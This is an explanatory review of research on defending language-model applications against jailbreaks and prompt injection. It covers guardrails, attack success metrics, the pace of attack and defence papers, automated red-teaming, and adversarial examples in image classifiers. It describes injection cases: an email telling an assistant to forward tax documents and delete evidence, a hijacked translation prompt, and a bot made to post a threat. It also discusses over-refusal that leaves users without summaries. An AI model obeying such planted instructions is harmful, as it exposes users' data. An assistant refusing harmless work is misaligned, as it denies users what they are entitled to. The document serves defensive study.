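# Securing language model applications against adversarial prompts: why the research moves quickly and what remains unsolved

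## What are guardrails, and what are they meant to stop?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers use these models to build applications such as chatbots, search assistants, and programs that write code or manage email. A guardrail is any measure developers use to keep such an application within its permitted behaviour. It may sit inside the model, around it, or in the system through which the model acts. Some guardrails only catch ordinary mistakes. It is harder to withstand adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to make a model do something its developer or user does not want.

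Most adversarial prompts are either jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a model to produce something its developer forbids, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, text that enters an application replaces or alters the application's instructions. The injection is indirect when a third party plants that text in a web page or an email for the model to read. Work on stopping both now has its own surveys and conference tutorials. In one tutorial, *Guardrails and Security for LLMs*, Rebedea, Derczynski and colleagues (2025) observed that robust guardrails remain hard to enforce even on models trained to be harmless.

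### From text to action

A language model receives a single text, which the application assembles. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, noted with some surprise that developers were building products on GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, by joining strings. A translation service could send the model a fixed sentence asking for a translation, followed by whatever the customer typed. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, his collected posts on the subject, describes how applications that look things up usually work. The software takes the user's question, searches a store of documents for relevant passages, pastes the passages and the question into a single prompt, and sends that to the model.

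One developer who built a documentation chatbot this way asked it about the meaning of life, and it answered as a witty gerbil. This happened without any attack, because the software had retrieved release notes that included a sample command telling a model to play a gerbil. Developers can label parts of the text with role tags (system, user, assistant), but the tags end up in the same sequence as everything else. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models do not reliably keep the labelled parts apart, as Willison reported in 2026.

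An assistant that can read, search and send a user's email might be asked to summarise the unread messages. The model's input would contain the developer's instructions (what the assistant is for, which tools it has, how to call them), then the user's request, then the messages themselves. One message, from a stranger, includes text telling the assistant to set the summary aside, find the user's tax documents and forward them to the stranger. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) uses this hypothetical to explain the risk to Atlas, a browser with an agent that clicks and types on the user's behalf. In a May 2023 talk, Willison described a similar email that targeted password-reset messages and also told the assistant to delete the evidence.

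This matters only when software acts on the model's output. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools such as email, a browser or a file system. The model only writes text. When it writes a tool call, which names a tool and the values to pass to it, ordinary software recognises the call, runs it, and appends the result to the text. The model continues from the longer text, perhaps with another call, until it writes a final answer. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) summarises two early methods, Toolformer and ReAct. Toolformer trained a model to infer which tool to call, when, and with what values. ReAct had a model alternate between written reasoning and actions while taking in the results.

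In the inbox example, the first call returns the unread messages, including the stranger's text. If the model follows that text, its next call searches for tax documents and the one after that sends them. The software that sends the email cannot detect the problem from the call alone, because the call is well formed and the user gave the assistant permission to send mail.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

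Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which a program pastes a user's input into a command and the input contains a command of its own. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which text submitted for translation made GPT-3 print a phrase of his choosing instead of translating it. In one version, the trick worked even though the developer's part of the prompt warned the model about it. On 15 September, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer anyone who mentioned remote work. Many people tried to manipulate it, and one got it to post a threat against the president.

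Programmers prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data to the database separately. Willison initially hoped that language models could separate instructions from data in a similar way. By April 2023, he had added a note to his post saying that this was extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

Soon after ChatGPT's release, users began calling their ways around its restrictions "jailbreaking". They typically set up a fictional scenario in which the restrictions did not apply. The attacker in these cases was the user, and as long as that was true, the main harm from subverting a translation tool was a bad translation for the attacker.

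Greshake and colleagues dropped that assumption. They described how an attacker who never touches the application can leave text where the application will find it, which they called indirect prompt injection. Their demonstrations worked against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines, and test applications they had built on GPT-4. An attacker can put the text on a web page that a search will retrieve, send it by email, or trick people into pasting it in themselves. Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, and instructions on that page affected the model even when a human could not see them. Greshake and colleagues found counterparts to most standard types of computer crime, including data theft, fraud, malware that spreads from inbox to inbox, and false summaries of honest documents.

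The terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" have never had fully settled meanings. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. By his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted and untrusted text, while jailbreaking targets the safety measures in the model itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treated jailbreaking as a part of direct prompt injection, which Willison called a misclassification. Greshake and colleagues also used "prompt injection" for attacks that get around content restrictions. It is easier to tell the two apart by looking at the people involved than at the wording of the attack.

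| Attack | Who attacks | Who suffers | What counts as success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreak | The user | The developer, and anyone the forbidden output helps to hurt | The model produces what its developer forbids |
| Direct prompt injection | The user | Mainly the developer of the application | The application abandons its task or reveals its instructions |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party who can place text where the model will read it | The user, and anyone whose data the application can reach | The application carries out the third party's instruction |

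A real attack can fit both rows, since a third party can plant a jailbreak in a web page. But the distinction matters when building a guardrail. A judge who sees only the output of a jailbroken model can usually tell that something has gone wrong, because the developer forbids the output itself. If a third party's instructions make an assistant email a tax document, the same judge sees an ordinary email that the user might well have asked it to send to an accountant. Whether the email is a breach depends on who wanted it sent, and the judge can't determine that from the output alone.

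### Where a guardrail can sit

Researchers define "guardrail" differently. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of defences against jailbreaks, use the word only for external mechanisms that monitor a model's inputs and outputs without altering the model. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in a separate *SoK* survey of 272 studies, also count the developer's written instructions, but put training in a separate category. In the broad sense, a guardrail can go in four places.

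The easiest guardrail to add is an instruction in the prompt. The developer tells the model to treat the contents of emails as material to summarize and never as orders, an approach that Willison calls "prompt begging".

Training changes the model itself. For example, it can teach the model an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions take priority over the user's, and the user's over any in text that tools return. OpenAI trains its Atlas agent against attacks found by the company's own automated attacker, aiming to make the agent ignore the planted text and continue the user's task.

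A filter is a separate classifier that reads the model's inputs or outputs and blocks anything it classifies as unsafe. In the inbox case, it could check each message before it reaches the model and block the stranger's, or check whatever the assistant is about to send.

A system-level defence uses ordinary software outside the model to restrict what the model can read, call or send. For example, the assistant might have no sending tool while it summarises, or might need the user to click before it sends any mail. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), mainly emphasises this kind of defence, because an attacker who controls the model can use every tool the model has.

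Developers normally combine these guardrails, which makes sense because they fail in different ways. Prompt instructions, training and filters (at least those built on language models) all depend on a model judging text correctly, which it will do most of the time. A model cannot use a tool it doesn't have, even if the stranger's text has completely fooled it. But preventing an assistant from sending mail does only that. The assistant can still falsely tell the user that the bank has changed its account number.

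### What to measure

Any claim that a guardrail works needs a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they know, what they can change and what they want. Hong and colleagues sort attackers by access. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, a gray-box attacker also gets limited signals such as the probabilities the model assigns to words, and a white-box attacker has the model's parameters. In the inbox example, the stranger wants the tax documents, has never seen the developer's instructions, and can only send an email. If the stranger had a copy of the assistant to practise on, they could make the attack adaptive, meaning that they revise it in response to the particular defence, and a guardrail that stopped the original attack might then fail.

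The usual measure of security is the attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or test scenarios in which an attack reaches its goal. The two can give very different results. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts on each of 100 test inboxes, and exactly one attempt succeeds in each of 40 inboxes and none succeed in the rest. The attack success rate is 4% by attempts and 40% by scenarios. The 40% figure is more relevant if an attacker can send ten emails.

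Where a filter guards a model, an attack has to beat both. Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if the filter allows the exchange and the model also produces the harmful response, and they report separately how often attacks get past the filter, since the model may still refuse a prompt that the filter missed. They write the attacker's aim as

$$\sup_{P}\ \Pr_{R \sim \mathrm{LLM}(P)}\big(\mathrm{JUDGE}(R,G)=\mathrm{True}\big)$$

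where P ranges over all possible prompts, R is the model's response, G is the harmful goal, and JUDGE is a classifier that decides whether the response meets the goal. The symbol "sup" picks out the best that any prompt could do, so the formula describes the worst case from the defender's side. No test can try every prompt. If some tested prompt succeeds 30% of the time, the worst case is at least 30%, and the test puts no ceiling on how much higher it could be.

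The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a filter wrongly blocks. Utility is a broader term for how well the protected system still does its legitimate work. Wang and colleagues use the false positive rate to measure utility, which is reasonable for a filter that either blocks a message or lets it through unchanged. But the rate doesn't capture the loss of utility when a change to the prompt or the training blocks no requests but makes all of the system's summaries slightly worse.

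Security figures need these other numbers beside them because an assistant can have an attack success rate of zero and still be useless. Suppose an assistant answers every request with an apology, and it is run on 100 inboxes that contain an attack and 100 that do not. No attack succeeds. A stronger test would not change this, because the response never depends on the prompt, so the formula above also gives zero for any harmful goal. But the assistant also fails to summarise any of the 100 harmless inboxes, a false positive rate of 100%.

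Milder versions of this problem appear in real results. Hong and colleagues ran 20 attacks and nine defences on 11 models, and found that a low attack success rate sometimes reflected a model's failure to carry out the request in its disguised form. Some attacks hide a request by rewriting it, for instance in a cipher, and a model that cannot decode the cipher will look safe only because it did not understand the request. Hong and colleagues also found that some defences made models worse at ordinary tasks, and that adding a defence sometimes turned a harmless response into a harmful one.

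Refusal causes another problem when the attacker is a third party. If the assistant stops work whenever it detects planted instructions, the tax documents are safe, and most scoring schemes count the attack as a failure. But the stranger can now deprive the user of a summary every morning by sending one email. This is a denial-of-service attack, which Greshake and colleagues also listed. It would be better for the assistant to leave out the stranger's message, or mention it as suspicious, and summarise the rest. The attack success rate is zero whether the assistant does this or gives up, so a tester also has to check for the summary.

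## Why is this research expected to move quickly?

David Wagner, a computer security researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, ended his talk *Security for Large Language Models* by calling the field exciting and fast-moving (Wagner, 2024). He gave no figures for its pace, but his slides included an example in which two defences from his own group had cut the success rate of prompt injections from about 95% to 1% or less. A few slides later, he described TAP, an automated attack adapted to prompt injection, as very powerful and asked whether there was any plausible way to defend against it.

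Later surveys make the same claim for somewhat different reasons. In June 2025, Wang and colleagues called jailbreak guardrails a rapidly evolving field, citing the spread of new attacks and the many teams each building their own defence. *Bridging AI and Software Security* (2025) dates the rapid change from 2022, while *LLM agents security duality* (2026) dates it from 2023 and attributes it to the spread of software frameworks for building agents. In industry, Scott Clinton chairs the generative AI security project at OWASP, a community that publishes free guidance on software security. He said in September 2026 that the subject had moved "incredibly quickly from an emerging concern to an operational priority". His remark is weak evidence on its own, since it appeared in a press release that also announced new sponsors (OWASP, 2026).

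Moving quickly could mean that papers appear quickly, that attacks and defences replace each other quickly, or that the risk to users falls quickly. The evidence for rapid publication is strong, and the evidence for rapid replacement is fairly good. Neither is good evidence that the risk is falling, because researchers could publish a new defence every month, and an attack that defeats it the month after, without making users any safer.

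### How fast papers appear

The most detailed count comes from Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract every named attack from 932 papers in a public database kept by Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing language models. They excluded attacks that tamper with a model's training and kept only those that work on a finished model. At least one attack of this kind was mentioned in 863 of the papers.

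| Half-year | Papers | Attacks the papers presented as new |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January–June 2023 | 3 | 11 |
| July–December 2023 | 42 | 68 |
| January–June 2024 | 74 | 101 |
| July–December 2024 | 120 | 142 |
| January–June 2025 | 183 | 235 |
| July–December 2025 | 182 | 259 |
| January–June 2026 (incomplete) | 259 | 357 |

The totals by calendar year are 45 papers in 2023, 194 in 2024 and 365 in 2025. The count in the last row is already 42% above that for the first half of 2025, even though the paper dates from May and so doesn't cover the full six months. Growth has not been steady, since the counts for the two halves of 2025 were level.

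The table probably overstates how much is new. Promptfoo's database concentrates on attacks, and the company does not publish its rules for including a paper, so some of the growth may come from more thorough collecting. Researchers also use different names for the same attack. GCG, a 2023 method that automatically searches for strings of characters that make a model comply, appears under 29 names across 376 papers. Iyer and colleagues merged such duplicates and reduced 6,366 mentions of attacks to 2,521 distinct attacks.

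Some of the growth also has nothing to do with security. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the limitations of language models, found that the share of papers about language models rose nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2025 on arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review. The share rose more than fivefold at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. Work on limitations grew even faster and made up over 30% of language model papers by 2025. Security was the fifth most studied limitation, behind reasoning, generalisation, hallucination and bias. Its share of limitations research grew on arXiv, while the mix of topics at ACL stayed fairly stable.

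Peer-reviewed counts are much smaller. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) collected papers on language models and security from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. It lists 24 papers under the security of language models and 14 under the safety of generative AI. The rest use models for tasks such as finding bugs in code. Promptfoo's database has 239 papers from the same two years. The comparison is loose because *Chasing Shadows* leaves out the AI conferences where much of this work appears, but it suggests that preprints account for much of the measured speed.

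The number of papers has made the field hard to follow, even for specialists. Hong and colleagues compare their survey with 26 earlier surveys, toolkits and benchmarks, a dozen of which are plain literature surveys. They also explain that results are hard to combine because two papers can report success rates for the same attack while using different helper models, limits on the number of attempts, and judges of what counts as harmful.

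### How fast attacks and defences replace each other

The short life of standard benchmarks is better evidence of turnover in this research than a rising number of papers, which could come from everyone working on the same few unsolved problems. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases, and models saturate it when they score so well that it no longer distinguishes between them. The dates below concern prompt injection against agents and come from *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from Google DeepMind.

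| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2024 | AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two benchmarks, test agents against static attacks, which the testers write before they meet the defence |
| Mid-2025 | The most capable new models resist these attacks, and the benchmarks saturate |
| Autumn 2025 | Adaptive attacks break twelve defences that static attacks had barely touched |
| Autumn 2026 | Attacks from a public red-teaming competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models |
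| November 2026 | DeepMind's automated attacker succeeds in 34 of 100 scenarios against the most resistant model it faces |

Red teaming means authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses. In the Gray Swan Arena competition, members of the public tried to plant instructions that agents would follow.

Two benchmarks lasted about a year, and the attacks that made them obsolete followed within months. The attacks from the competition then lasted about another year. This turnover is quick by the standards of most sciences, though much slower than the weekly news about AI might suggest. Two rounds are also limited evidence for predicting a third.

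The sequence is less tidy than it looks in the table. Kurakin and colleagues date the saturation of the static benchmarks to mid-2025 in one place and to autumn 2025 in another. The autumn 2026 figure covers transferred attacks, which are prompts that people wrote against some other model and testers then replayed. Such a prompt is a static attack by the time it reaches a new model, so the low figure doesn't show how the new models would fare against the same people if those people had time to adapt.

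November's test changed more than the attacker. Earlier benchmarks mostly tested whether an attacker could get an agent to do something harmful. Kurakin and colleagues instead tried to get harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as logging a blood pressure reading during a conversation about tutoring. They reasoned that a model might refuse a harmful action because it recognises the harm, even if it would otherwise have obeyed the planted text. They also switched off the defences that normally surround the Gemini models. Some of the gap between under 1% and 34% must come from these choices, but it isn't possible to say how much.

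### The models change, and so do the applications

One reason to expect this research to move quickly is that the models being protected keep changing. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026, the leader changed 17 times. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

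Developers do not move their applications to each new leading model, so the models that need protection change less often than the leader does. But a new model can behave quite differently under attack. Kurakin and colleagues ran the same attacker against three successive versions of Gemini Flash, with up to 150 attempts per scenario. Version 3.6 resisted in 3 of 100 scenarios, version 3.7 in 31 and version 3.8 in 34, so testing version 3.6 would have revealed little about version 3.7.

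Researchers often cannot repeat an earlier experiment on a new model. Most of those who built adaptive attackers have kept the code or the attacking model private for fear of misuse, so other researchers have to build their own each time a new model is released.

The tools for testing have had to adjust too. *LLM Security*, a set of slides for the 2025 tutorial by Rebedea and colleagues, describes how garak, an open-source testing program from NVIDIA, handles the problem. A developer who learns that a system passed 67% of some test has no way of knowing whether that is good. So garak also reports how the score compares with those of a set of recent models:

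$$z = \frac{s - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here s is the system's score, μ is the average score of the comparison models, and σ is their standard deviation, which measures how widely their scores spread. Suppose the comparison models average 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points. A score of 67% then gives z = 0.7, which is better than average. If newer models average 80% with the same spread, the unchanged system's 67% gives z = −1.3, which is poor by current standards. *LLM Security* specifies that the comparison models must be less than twelve months old and that garak's maintainers rerun them every few months.

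This cause would weaken if developers released models less often, or if successive models responded to attacks more similarly. It doesn't inherently favor attackers or defenders, because a new model can fix old vulnerabilities, as the Gemini figures suggest, and also introduce new ones.

The applications have changed as well. *Bridging AI and Software Security* divides the research into three phases. In 2021 and 2022, researchers mostly studied models in isolation. In 2023 they began to study the risks of models that use tools, and in 2024 and 2025 the security of whole systems, including the ordinary software around the model.

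Iyer and colleagues found the same shift when they counted distinct attacks. Most of the research is still about jailbreaks, which aim to get forbidden text out of a model, but their share of attacks fell from 92% in late 2023 to 74% in early 2026. Over the same period, the share of attacks that hijack a system or its tools rose from 5% to 16%.

Iyer and colleagues separate attacks that succeed when the model writes something from those that succeed when it does something. Defences against one group do not carry over to the other, which creates more work for researchers. For example, a filter that catches forbidden text can still pass an email carrying someone's tax documents. Every new way of connecting an agent to something else also raises its own questions. Shankar Krishnan of PromptArmor, a security company, listed connectors, skills and plugins as new things to protect in OWASP's press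 release.

Many problems in this field have still had little study. *LLM agents security duality* rates defences that deal with prompts as well established, and work on several agents interacting as largely exploratory. Iyer and colleagues checked six benchmarks and found that none tests for attacks that waste a system's resources. Yet one published attack of this type made models produce up to 46 times as much reasoning while their answers stayed correct, so a filter looking for harmful content would find nothing. Researchers can contribute quickly by being the first to fill such gaps. That should become harder once developers settle on a few standard ways to build agents, though they show little sign of doing so yet.

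Agents probably help attackers more than defenders, at least at first, because each new tool an agent can use gives an attacker more to gain from the same weakness.

### Experiments are cheap, and providers can respond in days

Many attacks on language models consist of ordinary sentences, so anyone with access to a chatbot can try one, see the result immediately and try again. This is unusual in computer security. Wagner compared attacks on generative AI to social engineering, in which the attacker manipulates a person rather than a program.

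Ordinary users have done a lot of the work of finding attacks. WildTeaming, a project described in *LLM Security*, searched large collections of real chatbot conversations for tricks users had invented and found about 5,700 clusters of distinct tactics. Hong and colleagues collected 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources and more than a million harmless prompts for comparison, and released them all. Researchers can test a new filter with that collection or with the tool garak, which comes with more than 150 attacks.

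Automated attacks also need little access to the target. Some methods train a small attacking model by trial and error, using only whether each attempt worked. The experiments by Kurakin and colleagues allowed at most 320 attempts per scenario, or 32,000 queries to the defended model across all 100 scenarios. A university group could easily afford that many queries, although running the attackers costs extra.

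Defenders benefit from cheap experiments too, since they can run the same attacks before release. But Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, notes that academics can often show with modest equipment that a system is breakable, whereas making it robust may mean re-engineering a product, which an academic group can rarely do when the product belongs to someone else.

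Companies that host their own models can act quickly. *LLM Security* notes that OpenAI responds to some weaknesses in ChatGPT within days by changing the software around the model. The slides also give a typical timeline for an exploit. On the day of discovery, it circulates in private chats and small online communities. It reaches social media within a week, and the major providers tend to respond by then. Preprints follow after 30 to 90 days, and their authors often claim a new finding because they never saw the earlier discussions. A thorough academic publication takes from 100 to more than 400 days.

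These are round numbers from people who work in the field, and the slides give no data to support them. If they are roughly right, academic publication lags well behind practice. The top model on Epoch's index holds its place for a median of seven weeks, so it would change between two and eight times before an exploit appeared in an academic publication. By then, the provider has hopefully fixed the weakness.

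Some of the delay in publishing is deliberate. The usual disclosure practice is to tell the provider about a weakness and give it a fixed period to respond, commonly 30 to 90 days, before publishing. ACL conferences have required disclosure since April 2025. The waiting period protects users while the provider works on a fix, but it also limits how fast a careful researcher can publish.

Quick fixes favour defenders only where the provider controls the system. Once a developer releases a model's parameters for anyone to download, it cannot change the copies people already have. A quick fix may also stop only the reported version of an attack. The provider then has to respond to the next variant, so the field speeds up while the underlying weakness remains.

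### Models now attack and defend other models

Human red teamers are inventive, but they are expensive and get tired. Researchers have handed more of the work to language models. DeepMind's attacker, for example, runs 16 agents in eight teams. The agents propose planted texts, see how the target responds, post notes on shared boards and study each other's best attempts. Gemini also generated most of the test's contents, including 249 imaginary tools for the target model to use.

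An attack's success depends heavily on the quality of the attacking model. Against Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant target in the study, three versions of Gemini Flash failed in all 100 scenarios with 150 attempts each. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded against itself in 13. If this pattern holds, each improvement in general capability also produces a better attacker, and researchers will have to retest defences that looked secure against the previous one.

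Of the reasons this research moves quickly, automation is therefore the least likely to fade while models keep improving. It may also make experiments harder for outsiders. Anyone can still try sentences on a chatbot, but testing the best-defended models may require an attacking model as capable as the target, perhaps one without its usual safety restrictions. Kurakin and colleagues queried the Gemini models without safety classifiers, an option that most university groups don't have. Weaker targets are still easy to attack. Attacks succeeded in 99 of 100 scenarios against each of three open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download).

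Automation helps defenders too, as in OpenAI's training of its Atlas agent. Kurakin and colleagues also cite GPT-Red, in which an attacking model and a defending model improve by competing with each other. The defender trains on the new weaknesses that the attacker finds.

Developers have one advantage over outside attackers because they can show a model's reasoning to their own red teams while hiding it from the public. Many models write out this reasoning before they answer, and an attacker that can read it does better. In DeepMind's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash never successfully attacked Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts when it couldn't see the target's reasoning, but succeeded in 8 of 100 scenarios when it could. Whether a developer finds the important weaknesses first still depends on how thoroughly it searches, and an attacker needs only one that the developer missed.

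Even reading the literature is now partly automated. Iyer and colleagues could cover hundreds of papers because a model did the extraction and almost all of the sorting. Earlier manual surveys typically covered 50 to 150. People who checked 200 of the model's classifications judged 92% of them correct.

### Money, people and standards

Many kinds of organization back this research. In his slides, Wagner thanks Google, OpenAI, C3.ai, the US National Science Foundation, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and KACST, a Saudi state research agency. Security companies also employ researchers directly. Iyer, Jamshidi and their two co-authors, for example, work for Palo Alto Networks, which sells products for protecting AI systems.

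Many practitioners are interested in securing generative AI, and this interest speeds up research because companies that worry about a problem will pay for testing and protection. In September 2026, OWASP announced that its generative AI security project had passed 30,000 members and gained four sponsors. Its latest list of risks had reached 10,000 downloads in 48 hours. The membership figure counts people who joined on LinkedIn, so it measures interest better than it measures research.

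Public competitions collect attacks from people who would never write a paper. HackAPrompt, a global contest in 2023, gathered adversarial prompts, and the Gray Swan Arena later gathered attacks on agents. Both gave researchers examples that a small laboratory would have struggled to produce.

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications also gives some idea of how much the problems themselves have changed. It first appeared in 2023. The 2025 edition dropped model theft and added two categories, for leaked developer instructions and for weaknesses in the databases that applications search. OWASP published the next edition on 3 August 2026. It kept all ten categories, reordered eight and renamed one, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

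SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reported that prompt injection stayed first and the disclosure of sensitive information stayed second. Excessive agency, or giving an application more power to act than is safe, rose to third. Improper output handling, or using a model's output without checking it, fell to tenth. OWASP had already published a separate list for agents in December 2025, because some of the risks agents face had no equivalent in a single exchange with a chatbot.

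OWASP changed its ranking method more than its categories. For the first time, it compared its members' votes with a collection of real incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post from a security vendor, puts the number of incidents at 7,714. The ranking was still based mainly on the votes, and the incidents did not always match them. Michael Bargury of Zenity, another security company, said the two matched most clearly on excessive agency.

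A list that keeps its ten headings suggests that the main categories of risk have begun to settle, even while the attacks and defences within them keep changing. That could eventually slow the field, since new types of problem become harder to find. For now, standards probably add work. The same press release introduced an Agent Control Standard, meant to turn guidance about agents into controls that software can enforce while the agents run, and someone will have to build and test those controls.

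Of the causes of rapid research, funding and public interest are the most likely to change with fashion. Sponsors can leave, and companies may spend less if a few years pass without a serious incident. The money pays for research on attacks as well as defences, because companies that sell protection need people to find the attacks their products should stop.

### Attack papers are easier to write

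Academic incentives also speed up the research, more for attacks than for defences. Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 AI security surveys from leading security conferences and, after removing duplicates, counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In a further set of surveys, the average ratio was 2.15 to 1. These figures cover all of AI security, including image recognition and speech, so the ratio for adversarial prompts could be different.

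Zhang's explanation applies to language models. Each new model or interface gives researchers something new to attack, and breaking one version of one model can be enough for a paper. Someone proposing a defence has to show that it works across many models and against attackers who adapt, without making the system less useful. Attack papers are therefore usually quicker to finish. They are also safer for their authors, since nobody can later show that the attack never worked, whereas a defence that looks sound on publication can fail a few months later.

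Publication venue also seems to matter. Among the papers Zhang classified, security conferences and journals published 2.1 attack papers for every defence paper, while AI venues published close to equal numbers of each. At NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, defence papers were in the majority. The difficulty of defence can't fully explain the balance if it depends so much on who reviews the work.

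In 2024, Wagner listed four automated jailbreaking methods "and many more", and said that in his opinion further jailbreaks were not the field's highest priority. The database counts have grown every year since.

Counts of published papers may exaggerate the imbalance, however, because they could miss some of the fastest defensive work. As Zhang acknowledges, companies have good reasons to protect their models but few to explain how they do it. A university team that breaks a commercial system will usually publish, while the engineers who repair it may never describe the fix publicly.

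## Could fast research still leave the problem unsolved?

Machine learning researchers have spent more than a decade on a similar but simpler problem, in which an attacker makes small changes to an image so that a model mislabels it. They have published thousands of papers and still have not solved it.

### A decade of work on image classifiers

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it in a way people could hardly see. The same change could also fool a second classifier trained on different pictures. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many of the proposed defences, showed one in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial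 Machine Learning*. A classifier correctly labels a photograph of a tabby cat with 88% confidence. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, but the classifier labels it guacamole with 99% confidence.

As Carlini said, nobody is going to turn cats into guacamole. Researchers cared because the errors pointed to a general weakness, and because they could turn it into a precise test. In the most common version, each colour value in the picture may change by at most 8/255. Computers usually store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move each one up or down by eight steps, about 3% of the range. The attacker wins by finding a change δ such that

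$$f(x+\delta) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad |\delta_i| \le \tfrac{8}{255}\ \text{for every } i$$

where x is the original picture, f is the classifier, y is the correct label, and i runs over the colour values. The bound is there to keep the correct label fixed. If the attacker could swap the cat for a dog, "dog" would be the right answer and the classifier would have made no mistake.

This test is convenient because a short program can run the attack. During training, software calculates how a small change to each of the model's parameters would affect its error (this is the gradient) and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. An attacker does the same calculation for the picture and adjusts the colour values to increase the error:

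$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

L is the error, α is the size of each step, and Proj pulls any value past the bound back within it. As a security researcher, Carlini found this surprising because no similar procedure finds the bugs in ordinary software.

Although defences were easy to check in principle, many published ones did not work. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven of them made the gradient useless to an attacker, for example by adding a processing step that has no gradient or by randomly altering each picture. This made the standard attack fail, but the adversarial examples still existed. The researchers approximated the gradient in other ways and broke six of the seven defences completely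 and the other partly.

Testing then improved. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that almost nobody tested defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly everyone did by 2020. Yet they broke all thirteen of the recent defences they chose from leading conferences, using only well-known techniques. A common mistake in testing defences was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

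Carlini's talk includes an extreme case from a top security conference. The defended classifier got 92% of ordinary pictures right, and its accuracy rose to 100% when he ran the paper's own attack on a sample. He changed one character in the code, which reversed the direction of the attack, and accuracy fell to 5%.

One approach held up better. Adversarial training shows the model attacked pictures during training, so that it learns to label those correctly too. In symbols, it looks for parameters θ that minimise

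$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta, y; \theta)\Big]$$

which is the average, over the training pictures, of the worst error an attacker could cause within the bound ε. Athalye and his co-authors could not refute the claims for this method, although it left the model with only 47% accuracy under attack.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best accuracy under attack has since risen to 75.28% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. The two figures come from different attacks, so the comparison is rough, but the progress is real, if modest after so much work. The same model gets 93.6% right when nobody is attacking, so an attacker can still make it misclassify about 18 more pictures in every 100. The best undefended model gets 99.5%, so the protection also lowers ordinary accuracy by about six points. Carlini counted more than nine thousand papers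 on the subject and said that progress had levelled off after 2020.

Much of this history comes from a small group of researchers who specialise in breaking defences, and Carlini co-wrote both the 2018 and the 2020 study. They had an interest in finding failures, but they released their code, and the teams behind twelve of the thirteen defences in the 2020 study agreed that the attacks worked. The other team did not reply.

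### Average-case and worst-case robustness

Many of the broken defences did stop the attacks their authors had tried. They had some average-case robustness, meaning resistance to typical attacks, but their authors had claimed worst-case robustness, meaning resistance to even the strongest attack. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines worst-case robustness as one minus the risk from the worst attack the threat model allows, where the risk can be the attack's chance of success. An average-case measure would instead use the average risk over a collection of attacks.

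A model's average attack success rate can be very low even when its worst-case robustness is poor. Suppose a tester has 1,000 attacks, of which 999 never work and one works 90% of the time. The average success rate is 0.09%, but worst-case robustness is at most 10%. If someone posts the successful attack online and everybody copies it, the average success rate climbs towards 90%, even though the model hasn't changed. The average therefore depends partly on which attacks people are using at the time.

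Real systems show similar gaps. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes image classifiers that beat humans on ordinary pictures but do no better than random guessing under attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) notes that a system can score well on average across many types of attack and still do worse than guessing on the hardest type.

Average-case robustness may be all a developer needs if a successful attack does little damage or an attacker gets only a few tries. It is much less reassuring when attacks are easy to repeat. An attack with a 0.1% chance of success on each independent try has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries, and a real attacker would also learn from the failures.

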